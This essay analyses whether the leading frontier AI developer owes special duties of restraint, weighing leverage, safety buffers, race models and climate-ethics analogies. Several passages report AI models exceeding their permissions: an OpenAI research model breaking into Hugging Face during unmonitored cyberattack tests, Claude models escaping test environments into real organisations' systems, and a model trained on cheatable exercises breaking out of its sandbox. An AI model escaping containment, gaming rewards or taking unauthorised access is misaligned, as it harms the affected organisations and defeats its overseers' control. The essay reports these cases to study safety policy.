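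None of this by itself gives the most influential member a heavier duty. But Collins says that a member's share of a group's duty might depend on its power within the group, whereas its share of the blame seems to depend on what it contributed to the wrong. She presents this as plausible but does not argue for it there. It fits the case of the swimming teacher, who has the largest part in the rescue but did nothing to cause the danger.

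### Comparing the levers

The factual premise is that the leader is best able to bring about restraint. The leader has at least four levers, and the table gives a rough judgement of how far three other parties share them. Nvidia stands in for chip suppliers.

| Lever | Leader | Second-placed developer | US government | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering to give up something rivals fear | Strong | Strong towards the leader, weaker towards others | Strong towards China | Weak |
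| Having its safety practices copied | Moderate | Moderate | Weak, but it can make rules | Weak |
| Getting a hearing from officials | Strong | Strong | Holds the offices itself | Strong |
| Knowing first what new models can do | Strong | Follows some months later | Depends on companies and testers | Very weak |

Rivals keep going partly because they fear what the leader will do next, so an offer to stop from the leader removes more of their fear than an offer from anyone else. An offer from the second-placed company can similarly reassure the leader, whose chief worry about a halt is being overtaken, most likely by that company. In a race between two companies, each promise is useless without the other, and neither company has more leverage. With five companies, the leader's promise matters to all four followers, while the second-placed company's matters chiefly to the leader. This difference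 is probably the best argument that the leader has more leverage than any other developer.

The offer also has to be believable, and long contracts for computing power make it less so. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone had entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it in commitments that run for years. A rival could reasonably doubt that a company with such bills would stay stopped for long. The leader also gains from any freeze that locks in the ranking, as Hobbes's rule about equal terms shows. A trailing company that calls for a pause isn't neutral either, because it could use the time to catch up. Neither is in the position of the swimming teacher, but the leader can make its offer more convincing by including terms that weaken its own position, such as letting followers close part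 of the gap.

When rivals copy a company's practice, it is harder to attribute this to the company's lead in capability. After Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic, Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Musk endorsed Amodei's position and Hassabis endorsed its direction. If OpenAI was ahead that month, as its unreleased model suggests, then the leader copied a follower. Microsoft's AI division, which is not regarded as the frontier leader, also published a draft code of conduct for its models in September and opened it to six weeks of public comment. A company doesn't need to be first in capability to start a practice, although whether rivals follow a strong first mover when doing so requires more sacrifice has to be judged from the evidence on leadership.

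Rosenbacke and colleagues also looked at fifty older safeguards, from football referees to banking supervision, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. This supports the idea that starting alone can work. It is weak evidence of how often starting alone works, because a list of safeguards that still exist leaves out the rules that one party adopted and everyone else ignored. The finding also doesn't show that the first party was the strongest in its field.

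Officials listen to the leader's rivals as well as to the leader. All five large American developers signed the Accord, whatever their rank. A company's standing with a government also depends on politics, and Amodei's reputation among Trump's supporters would hamper him whether Anthropic was first or fifth. Developers can also use their influence over officials to block restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recognises a "negative" second-order duty not to thwart attempts at a solution, with fossil fuel companies as the obvious offenders. A developer that officials trust could block a law on pacing more easily than it could get one passed, so its leverage gives it a strong reason not to lobby against such a law.

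The leader's clearest advantage is its knowledge of the newest models. While its lead lasts, nobody else can observe first-hand what its best model can do. The second-placed company will learn the same things later. A chip supplier may know how much hardware a customer has bought, but that reveals little about what a model does. Governments and outside evaluators see what companies let them see, though evaluators with employee-level access would see far more.

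A developer can have a model without understanding it. Rosenbacke and colleagues relate that, in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. What happened after OpenAI disclosed the incident is a good example of this lever. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find this danger in its own records without anyone having to sign an agreement.

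The leader has a clear advantage in knowledge and probably one in the value of its offer. It has no evident advantage over the second-placed developer in being copied or in access to officials. It is still "best able" among developers, but the margin could be small and shrinks as its lead does.

### Parties with more power than the leader

The leader also lacks two levers that would do more than all four of its own. A government can compel companies, and Nvidia can cut off their chip supply. Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." They are talking about control, and a company can influence rivals that it can't control. Still, the US government could pass a law that binds all the American companies at once, and could exempt them from the competition rules that make a private pact risky. It could also offer China limits on the whole American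 industry, which no company can do. Governments also made the 1987 agreement that Rosenbacke and colleagues recall, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

Nvidia's power is more limited than it looks. It could delay or ration new chips, which would slow several developers together, but it would be refusing sales in its main business. It could not recall the chips developers already have, and Google designs chips of its own.

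A defender of the leader can reply that if the duty to start falls on whoever is best able, it falls on the US government, and the leader may wait. Collins's "Coordination Principle" seems to support this reply. According to a review of her book, *Group Duties*, the principle holds that members of an unorganised group have a duty to respond to one another when no other group is better able to meet the moral demand. If the US government is better able to impose a pause, perhaps the developers have no such duty.

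Someone better able to act excuses others only if there is some prospect that they will. If the lifeguard has gone home for the day, his being the better swimmer does not release the people on the beach from helping someone who is drowning. When the Treasury secretary says the country cannot pause, the developers have to plan for a government that will not act. If it did act, they would only have to give it honest information, accept its rules and not interfere with its efforts.

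Several parties can also have a duty to initiate at the same time. Collins holds that outsiders, above all states, have duties to influence corporations to do what they ought, while each corporation keeps its own duty. Caney thinks something similar about campaigners, economists and scientists, who each have different opportunities to act. A government's failure to legislate therefore doesn't excuse a company's failure to offer restraint, or vice versa. The leading developer can usefully ask the government to act, so the government's greater power is a reason for the developer to speak.

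This reply has two drawbacks, though. If several parties hold the duty, each can wait for another to use its leverage, and nobody proposes restraint. A duty meant to prompt action, and not only to assign blame afterwards, needs a rule about who speaks first. "The leader" is a serviceable rule among companies because the position is conspicuous, at least while everyone agrees who holds it. The reply also extends the duty to the second-placed developer, which has most of the same leverage, and so weakens the claim that the leader's duty is special.

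### The kind of special duty that leverage supports

Leverage gives only conditional support to a more demanding duty, under which the leader must accept losses that would excuse a follower. With the earlier invented numbers, an offer that raises the chance of a joint pause by ten points is worth making because the leader gives up very little by making it. A two-month halt would set the leader back much more, and to justify it by leverage, the leader would have to believe that the halt itself would influence its rivals. Without evidence for that belief, leverage supports a duty to organise restraint, but who should sacrifice most depends on other arguments, such as the size of the leader's safety buffer.

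The leader's position gives narrow but solid support to a different kind of duty, to disclose what it finds, because for some months only the leader can report what the newest models do. It should tell rivals and officials about dangerous capabilities early, in enough detail for them to check their own systems but without instructions for reproducing the danger. The second-placed company can't take over this duty, even if it is more conscientious.

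Leverage most clearly supports a duty to act sooner. The leader's offer probably matters more than anyone else's, the leader gives up little by making it, and it gives the others something to respond to, so the leader shouldn't wait for a follower or the government to speak first. But a follower that could make a credible offer has no excuse for staying silent if the leader does. Once the leader has offered its rivals fair terms and told them what it knows, its leverage gives it little reason to do more until they reply.

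## The lead as a safety buffer

A separate reason to ask more of the leader is that it may have time to spare. If a developer eight months ahead stops training for three months to work on safety, it is still ahead when it resumes, while a developer that was level with its rivals would resume three months behind them. The leader therefore seems to give up less by pausing than any other developer would, and people generally expect more of those who can help without giving up much.

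A leader's safety buffer is the delay it can accept without losing first place. If the buffer argument works, it supports going first and using up some of the lead, even if no rival responds. Leverage supports both acts only weakly. The buffer argument holds only if losing part of a lead does a developer less harm than losing the same time from a level position, and if the time makes the technology safer.

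### From countries to companies

In April 2025, before companies were arguing about pauses, Amodei applied the idea to countries. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argued that democracies with a clear lead over China could use part of it to work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, before building the most powerful systems. He expected limits on chip exports to give them a lead of one or two years.

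That October, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, applied it to a single company in *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk*. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Each plan suits a different amount of political will. In Plan C, governments do little, but the leading company is willing to use much of its lead, which Greenblatt counted in months, to make its models safe.

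The lead over China that Amodei described in November 2026, rarely more than six to twelve months, is shorter than the one he first had in mind. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him as still hoping in September that pacing would buy "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities. By November, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, he was saying that the United States had enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. But American companies can use that advantage as a buffer only if they all slow down together, because a company that slows down alone loses its buffer once its nearest American rival catches up.

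### What six months would cost

The economist Li Gan offers a way to put a price on a delay. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories in a race that begins with a system able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. The chance is proportional to

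exp(−0.075 × T),

where T is the month in which the laboratory arrives. Dividing this number by the total for all three laboratories gives the chance itself. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a given rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by about 2.5.

In one of Gan's examples, a laboratory is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other. Its chance of winning the prize is 55 per cent, compared with one in three when all are level. The table's other figures are new calculations from the formula, not Gan's results. They assume that one laboratory arrives six months late while its rivals arrive on schedule.

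| Laboratory that delays | Chance before | Chance after | Share of its chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, 12 months ahead of two level rivals | 55.2% | 44.0% | 20% |
| One of the two followers in that race | 22.4% | 15.6% | 31% |
| One of three level laboratories | 33.3% | 24.2% | 27% |

The leader still has the best chance, at 44 per cent against 28 for each rival. It has lost 11 percentage points, compared with 9 for a laboratory level with its rivals and about 7 for a follower. As a share of its original chance, though, the leader loses the least and the follower the most.

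A company deciding whether it can bear a delay would probably consider everything it has at stake. In Gan's calibration, the prize is worth three times what each laboratory would have without it. A six-month delay then reduces the leader's expected value by 12.7 per cent, a follower's by 12.3 per cent and a level laboratory's by 13.7 per cent. Those differences are much too small to support a special duty.

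A longer lead helps only if it is very long. Gan's proofs give the loss from one more month as 0.075 × p × (1 − p), where p is the laboratory's chance of winning. The loss is greatest when p is one half, which is the position of a leader about nine months ahead of two level rivals. A leader loses fewer percentage points per month than a laboratory level with its rivals only if its lead is more than about 18 months, the length of Gan's whole race.

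The argument is much stronger if the first to arrive takes everything. A leader with a 12-month lead can then wait six months and still win, so it loses nothing by waiting, whereas one of three level laboratories that did the same would go from one chance in three to none. This seems to be the race that people have in mind when they call a lead a buffer. But a follower also loses nothing by waiting, because it was going to lose anyway. The leader's delay differs because it holds back the frontier, which is a matter of the leader's influence on the danger rather than how much it loses by waiting.

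Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how strongly the market rewards being early. Giving up six months loses the leader fewer percentage points than it loses a level laboratory once the 0.075 in the formula roughly triples, to about 0.23. The 0.075 is the value at which three racing laboratories would each choose to put half their computing power into research, given that the prize makes up half of what they have at stake. Gan did not measure it in any market, and the same method would give 0.15 if the prize made up only a quarter. Applying the formula to a leader also goes beyond what the paper models, because Gan's laboratories start level and the paper lists visible leads among its omissions.

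The commercial race in 2026 looks more like the gradual kind. Anthropic earned far more than OpenAI in a quarter when OpenAI had a model at the frontier, and customers can switch when a better model appears. A company may instead believe that the first sufficiently powerful system will settle everything, including the balance of power between states. That company could use up its whole lead without harm, but going a week over would be catastrophic, so it would need to know the length of its lead very accurately.

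### Whether people in front are more careful

A leading developer may have room to be cautious without being cautious. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people behave when they are ahead and when they are behind.

The experiment recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company racing against one competitor. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player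 who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and their appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. Players in a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

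The claim in the title rests on an exploratory analysis run after these results. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out the player's first-round move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and loses statistical significance (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate changes sign, and players further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. The opponent's last move was a much more consistent predictor. A player who had just played Safe had about 80 per cent higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

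Winners also played Unsafe more often than losers did. The players started level and Unsafe was faster, so the only way to pull ahead was to play it more often than the competitor. Similarly, if precautions slow real companies down, the leader may be ahead partly because it took fewer of them.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI companies. The races were short and had two players, the bonus was a few pounds, and the penalty fell only on the winner, so the players never had to weigh a danger to everybody else. Each choice also depended on everything that had happened before it, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as causes. The results slightly support the idea that being ahead makes caution easier. If the paper's title is right, though, a leader that gives up some of its lead may make its followers less reckless, a benefit that counting only the losses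 from delay would miss.

### What Anthropic's November measures bought

Anthropic's measures of 30 November show how hard it is to tell how much of its lead a company has used. Whether Anthropic is the leader is debatable, but the calculation would be similar for any developer near the front.

Amodei called the six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial". Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, but starting one training run late would not necessarily delay capability by the same amount. Lifland published the AI Futures Project's estimates of what each measure would achieve, which are medians from a simulation with wide uncertainty.

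| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before a new model assists capabilities research, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 until nearly all white-collar work is |
| The same wait set by law at 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The forecasters think 2–3 days is a slight underestimate. The figure is low because Anthropic's other research continues while the run waits. There is a similar effect in Gan's model, where a laboratory that slows down reaches each later stage with more computing power. Halving its research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays its arrival only from 18 months to about 22.

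Under the prize formula, a company three months ahead of two level rivals would see its chance of winning fall from 38.5 to 35.9 per cent if it arrived a full six weeks late. If it arrived only three days late, its chance would fall by less than a fifth of a percentage point. So the pretraining delay was either a real sacrifice that gained some time or, as the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests, a very small one that gained hardly any.

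The waiting period should do more because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's latest model of this period and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays aren't longer because, during each wait, researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

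A delay also has to leave room for useful work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period, 10 days at first and perhaps 90 later, for testing each new version of a model before staff can use it for anything else. More capable models may need longer tests, because some of their problems, such as those that appear when many copies work together, take longer to surface. The proposal allows training of the next version to continue, partly because better methods would otherwise pile up and take effect all at once when training resumed. The same objection applies to putting off a pretraining run.

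Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance the frontier to alignment and other projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This may have been its largest sacrifice, because if they stay there, the move could set back Anthropic's capabilities more than the delay to pretraining. It is also the measure most directly aimed at making models safer. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", but a commercial lead is different from a lead in capability.

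As with OpenAI's pause in August, outsiders can't easily check any of this. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and was moving its chips to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, which suggests investors did not see a sacrifice. But the same essay also proposed a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals, so the rise is weak evidence of how they viewed the delay itself.

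### When a month of delay is worth most

A leader with a buffer of a few months has to choose when to use it. Gan's model assumes that the danger is concentrated near the end of the race. At full speed, the race lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, with three quarters of the cumulative hazard falling in the last 3 months. Gan takes the 75 per cent chance from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Greenblatt gave the same figure for a race with almost no effort at safety. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for catastrophe in general, so only the timing of the hazard matters here.

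The model implies that a leader should use most of its buffer before the last three months. A pause allows safety research to continue, and each month of it cuts all the danger still to come by about 8 per cent. But the company's current model stays in use during the pause and is as dangerous as before. Gan attributes half the danger to having such models in use and half to training stronger ones, and a pause stops only the second half.

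The table shows how the timing of a pause changes the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan chose the model's numbers so that a year-long pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 per cent. The other figures are new calculations from the equations in Gan's appendix. They assume that every laboratory pauses at once and later resumes at its previous speed.

| Pause begins | Risk with a one-month pause | Risk with a twelve-month pause |
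|---|---|---|
| At the start | 72% | 40% |
| After 9 months | 72% | 46% |
| After 15 months | 74% | 67% |
| After 17 months | 78% | 90% |

A one-month pause stops helping about two months before the end. By then the models are so dangerous to keep in use that the risk from another month of exposure outweighs the value of what the researchers learn. The best time to pause is before the dangerous stretch begins, when the existing models are fairly harmless and nearly all the danger is still ahead.

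This result depends heavily on two assumptions, and one is Gan's assumption that a paused model stays in use. A company that kept its newest model out of use during the pause, and perhaps withdrew some older ones, would avoid much of the exposure, so pausing much later could still be useful.

The other assumption is that a month of safety research teaches the same amount whenever it happens. Many people doubt this, since it is hard to study the faults of a system that doesn't exist yet. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* notes that some people argue against slowing down now because they think the best plan might be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stop. In Gan's model, a one-month pause after 15 months would do as much good as one at the start if researchers learned about twice as much in that month. They could plausibly do so, since they would have much better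 models to study by then. The best time to pause is therefore still an open question, though the last few weeks look like a bad choice unless the company can take its most dangerous model out of use.

Gan also estimates the effect of slowing the industry's research instead of stopping it, and finds that each month of delay reduces hazard by less in a faster race. In the 18-month race, an extra month removes about 11 points of hazard through added knowledge and adds back 2.6 through longer exposure. In a 9-month race, the reduction from knowledge is about the same, but longer exposure adds back 6.4 points because the same danger is packed into fewer months.

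These gains depend on the whole industry slowing together. Gan finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves only about a quarter of what the same restraint achieves as a common rule. If a leader three months ahead of two rivals, who are level with each other, paused alone for those three months at the start and the others carried on, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 72. The leader's own chance of the prize would fall from 38.5 to 33.3 per cent. Anyone who takes the 75 per cent seriously would think a three-point cut in the risk of catastrophe well worth a five-point smaller chance of a commercial prize. But in this model a follower that paused for the same three months would lower the risk by as much, since each laboratory adds a third of the danger, and would also lose only about 5 points of its chance of the prize.

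In the formula, a delay also sets the leader back by the same amount whenever it comes, because only the final arrival dates count. If Gan's assumptions about safety research are right, a leader benefits most from its buffer by using it early, when it knows least about how long its lead will last. A promise to use the lead later, when the danger is obvious, would then commit the leader to using it when it helps least.

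## Whether setting the pace makes the leader more responsible

Many people would find it strange that in Gan's model a follower's pause lowers the risk as much as a leader's. If AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, the company with the most capable models would seem to add the most danger, and so it should be the first to hold back. The argument has three premises:

1. The danger from AI grows as the frontier advances.
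2. The leader does more than anyone else to advance the frontier.
3. Whoever adds most to a danger should move first to reduce it.

If the argument is sound, the leader has a duty to show restraint even if it has no influence over its rivals and no lead time to spare. Similarly, a speeding driver ought to slow down even if he is late and nobody will follow his example.

### Causing a danger and being to blame for it

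A party is causally responsible for a danger if its actions helped cause it. It is morally responsible if others can fairly hold it to account, which usually means it could have foreseen the danger and avoided it without unreasonable sacrifice.

Suppose a lorry sheds its load on a main road, although the driver had strapped it down properly. He caused the hazard and is not to blame for it, but he should still put out the warning triangle. If he had been careless with the straps, he would owe more, including compensation and greater care in future. Causing a danger can therefore be enough to create a duty to act, which is why Miller's list of grounds for responsibility separates causation from blame. Someone who thinks the leading developer must propose restraint first doesn't have to show that it was reckless.

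Helping to cause a danger most directly supports a duty to stop adding to it. Every developer that adds to the danger has this duty, roughly in proportion to how much it adds. A duty to organise restraint among others needs a further argument, because a company can stop adding to the danger without speaking to anybody.

A developer that published a powerful method, or launched a product that drew new competitors into the field, can't undo the effects by halting its own training. To reduce the danger it helped create, it has to help persuade those competitors to stop. Past contributions are therefore a reason for a developer to organise restraint, while present ones are a reason to slow its own work. Being ahead today is at best evidence that a developer is now adding a lot to the danger.

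### Where the danger comes from

Whether the leader adds most to the danger depends on how the danger arises, and the two economic models of the race rest on opposite assumptions about how it arises.

Fudenberg and Koh tie the hazard to the frontier firm alone. They compare it to an unknown threshold, with disaster striking when the technology crosses it. When people cross a frozen lake in single file, only the person in front steps on untested ice. If the hazard works this way, the leader adds all of the danger, whether it is one month ahead or ten, and its followers add none. But if two firms are level, neither can reduce the danger by stopping alone, because the other will keep advancing.

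Gan assumes that every laboratory has its own frontier and that a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. The danger at each laboratory depends on how capable its model is, how fast the model is improving and how much safety research the laboratory has done. Three laboratories that move at the same pace each add a third of the total danger, even if one started some months earlier. A laboratory adds more danger than its rivals only by moving faster.

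Moving faster makes only a modest difference to the risk. Suppose one laboratory puts half of its computing power into research on new capabilities and two others each put in a quarter of theirs. By Gan's formulas, the fast laboratory finishes the race about four months before the others. A new calculation of the hazard along each path attributes about 39 per cent of the total to the fast laboratory and about 30 per cent to each of the others. If the fast laboratory slowed to its rivals' pace and they didn't react, the chance of catastrophe would fall from about 69 to about 66 per cent.

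The leader's share of the danger is therefore 100 per cent on one assumption and between a third and two fifths on the other. Neither paper tests its assumption against evidence. Gan uses the equal split to isolate the effects of competition, and warns that it does not estimate how much risk another developer would add. In a variant, Gan keeps each laboratory's hazard fixed, so a fourth laboratory adds to the total. If all four kept to the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 84 per cent, even if the newcomer stayed in last place.

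*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the "unilateralist's curse" to the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The curse is that when several parties can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. If the danger arises this way, a company's caution matters much more than its rank.

Whether a danger arises mainly at the frontier probably depends on the kind of danger. If AI systems begin to improve themselves beyond human control, this will most likely happen first at the frontier, and Fudenberg and Koh give such cases as their starkest examples. But a badly contained test or a product with weak safeguards can do harm at any company whose models are capable enough, even if the leader reached the same capabilities safely. The leader's share of the responsibility is probably larger than any one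 follower's, but well short of the whole.

### Three invented developers

Ash, Birch and Cedar are imaginary developers, and the numbers are invented too. Ash has the best model. Birch did the most to start the race, by publishing key methods and launching the product that led investors to fund the other two. Cedar mostly copies the others and tests very little. Carelessness means the danger a company adds for each unit of capability.

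| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present capability | **10** | 8 | 6 |
| Months by which its past work brought the frontier forward | 3 | **14** | 5 |
| Carelessness per unit of capability | 2 | 3 | **5** |
| Present danger, if it rises in proportion to capability | 20 | 24 | **30** |
| Present danger, if it rises with the square of capability | **200** | 192 | 180 |

Each company comes first on one of the top three rows. The last two rows combine capability and carelessness, and the companies' order reverses between them. The leader adds the least danger in the fourth row and the most in the fifth, where danger rises more steeply with capability. Nobody knows how steeply the danger from real models rises, so even perfect knowledge of each company's habits would not settle which one adds the most.

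The three companies also have different tasks. Cedar should improve its testing immediately, which requires no agreement with anyone. Birch inspired rivals and can't undo that, so it has the strongest reason to help organise restraint among them. If Ash slowed down, so would the frontier, at least until Birch caught up. Saying that "the leader" owes the first move assigns all three tasks to Ash.

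Companies are hard to rank by how much they have sped up AI development. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI's ChatGPT set off a commercial rush at the end of 2022. To estimate how many months each brought the frontier forward, we have to guess what would have happened without it, and we can't infer from either who leads at the end of 2026.

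It is also hard to rank companies by carelessness, because outsiders mostly learn only of incidents that companies find and disclose. Anthropic found its own cases of unauthorised access only after it went looking for them in July. Ranking companies by reported incidents would therefore penalise those that search hardest.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 shows how much danger one company's practices can create. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and it ran the tests without all the safeguards that protect its public products. It monitored its models' reasoning for signs of trouble in much of its other work, but not in these tests.

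OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It repeated the tests with the instructions and software it uses with its public ChatGPT models, and found that attempts to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

A monitoring tool also warned staff of suspicious activity on 27 June, but those on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings contributed to the attack. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

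None of these failures comes from being ahead. The leader could have left its monitors on, and a company in fifth place could make the same mistake. Capability still mattered, because a much weaker model could not have carried out the attack, but better practices would probably have stopped it early. OpenAI expects many other models to reach a similar level of capability soon.

An experiment at Anthropic separates the two causes more cleanly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers further trained one of the company's models on 80 exercises in which a model could earn high marks by cheating, then put it in simulated situations based partly on the July attack. The retrained model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems in the simulation, while the original model did not misbehave to the same degree. The extra training probably changed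 the model's conduct far more than its general ability, so the experiment is good evidence that careless training can make a model more dangerous at a given level of capability. Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it says its efforts to remove such exercises are a major reason its public models behave better.

Anthropic had made a large effort. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the exercises as faulty during the freeze. But it reviewed only samples of many of its evaluations, and only afterwards. The unauthorised access described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) happened because somebody had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside company's test environment.

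A court is now being asked to consider how much of the July attack was OpenAI's fault. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

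Amodei also thinks it a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, though as a competitor he has some reason to say the opposite, because less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He is right that other companies have reason to act, but a shared danger doesn't excuse a company that handled it badly. Bonta's allegations concern OpenAI's conduct, and they would be the same if OpenAI were the least advanced of the five American developers.

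The attack also made it harder for developers to claim that they could not have foreseen one. A company that runs unmonitored tests of this kind in 2027 will have less excuse than OpenAI had in June 2026, even if its models are less capable. A follower can therefore bear more moral responsibility than the leader, because the follower has seen what went wrong.

### Taking the lead on climate change

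The 1992 *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* gives every country some duty to protect the climate, but not the same duty. Under Article 3(1), countries should act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", so developed countries "should take the lead".

Writers on climate ethics mostly defend such a rule with three principles, which *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* defines. Under the polluter-pays principle, those who caused climate change pay in proportion to their contribution. Under the ability-to-pay principle, the wealthy pay in proportion to their wealth. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who gained from the activities that caused climate change pay. The treaty's phrase about responsibilities and capabilities fits the first two best, and its preamble, as published by the UNFCCC, notes that developed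 countries produced the largest share of past and current emissions.

The analogy with past emissions applies only partly to AI. Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet long after the factory that emitted it has closed, while a retired AI model no longer poses a threat. The lasting effects of a company's past work are the knowledge it produced and the investment and rivals it attracted. These give companies such as Birch a reason to do more, but they don't justify asking more of a leader that joined the race late.

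The ability-to-pay principle, which assigns duties according to wealth, is easier to apply to AI, but it also fails to single out the leader. Google and Meta can fund AI from their very large advertising businesses, so they would owe a lot under this principle whether or not their models were the best. It would be a sensible rule for dividing the cost of outside evaluators, or of research that helps every developer test its models.

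When governments wrote the climate treaty, the developed countries were the richest, had emitted the most in the past and were still emitting the most. All three grounds for going first applied to the same countries, so governments could agree on who should start without deciding which ground mattered most. Frontier AI developers may rank differently on wealth, past contribution and present capability. Anyone who argues that the leading developer should go first because rich countries do so on climate change overlooks this difference.

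The debate over the polluter-pays principle offers a better guide. Caney (2009) gives the principle an important role but thinks it needs revising. Knight's *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged* objects that Caney's revised view ignores the difference between emissions that are easy to avoid and those that are hard to avoid. That difference matters a great deal in AI. OpenAI could have run its existing monitors on its July tests without losing its competitive position. But any developer that trains a more capable model creates some danger it could avoid only by not training it. It makes sense to demand that every company remove the easily avoidable danger at once, and to ask for an agreement about the rest.

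In climate policy, naming who should go first hasn't ended the argument. *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* quotes India's national climate plan, which says that countries cannot be made to feel guilty for pursuing a "right to grow" for their poor. Donald Trump also appealed to fairness when he took the United States out of the Paris Agreement. A trailing AI company can't make India's claim, because it doesn't have millions of people to lift out of poverty, though a Chinese developer's government might make it on its country's behalf.

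### If the leader stops, somebody else arrives

A leader might accept all this and still reply that its restraint would change nothing. If it is four months ahead and stops, the second-placed developer will reach the same point four months later.

People have long defended other kinds of work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), the Polish translation of an essay by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, gives the example of a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, truthfully, that if he doesn't do it someone else will. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* discusses politicians who defend arms sales on the ground that the regimes would get their weapons from somewhere anyway.

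The objection is strongest on the assumption that makes the leader most responsible. If only the most advanced technology is dangerous, the leader adds all the danger, but the next developer will take its place if it stops, so stopping only postpones the danger. On Gan's assumption, the leader adds only its own share, and stopping removes that share because the followers were already adding theirs. So on neither assumption is the leader both uniquely responsible and able to remove the danger for good by stopping alone.

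Postponement can still be valuable. At the rate of learning Gan assumes, four more months of safety research would cut the danger still ahead by about 29 per cent, leaving aside the risk from models already in use. That reduction depends on the next developer having the results, so a leader that stops does far more good if it publishes what it learns about safety. If Ash stops and a careless company overtakes it, however, the danger could grow, and the case for keeping a lead depends heavily on that possibility.

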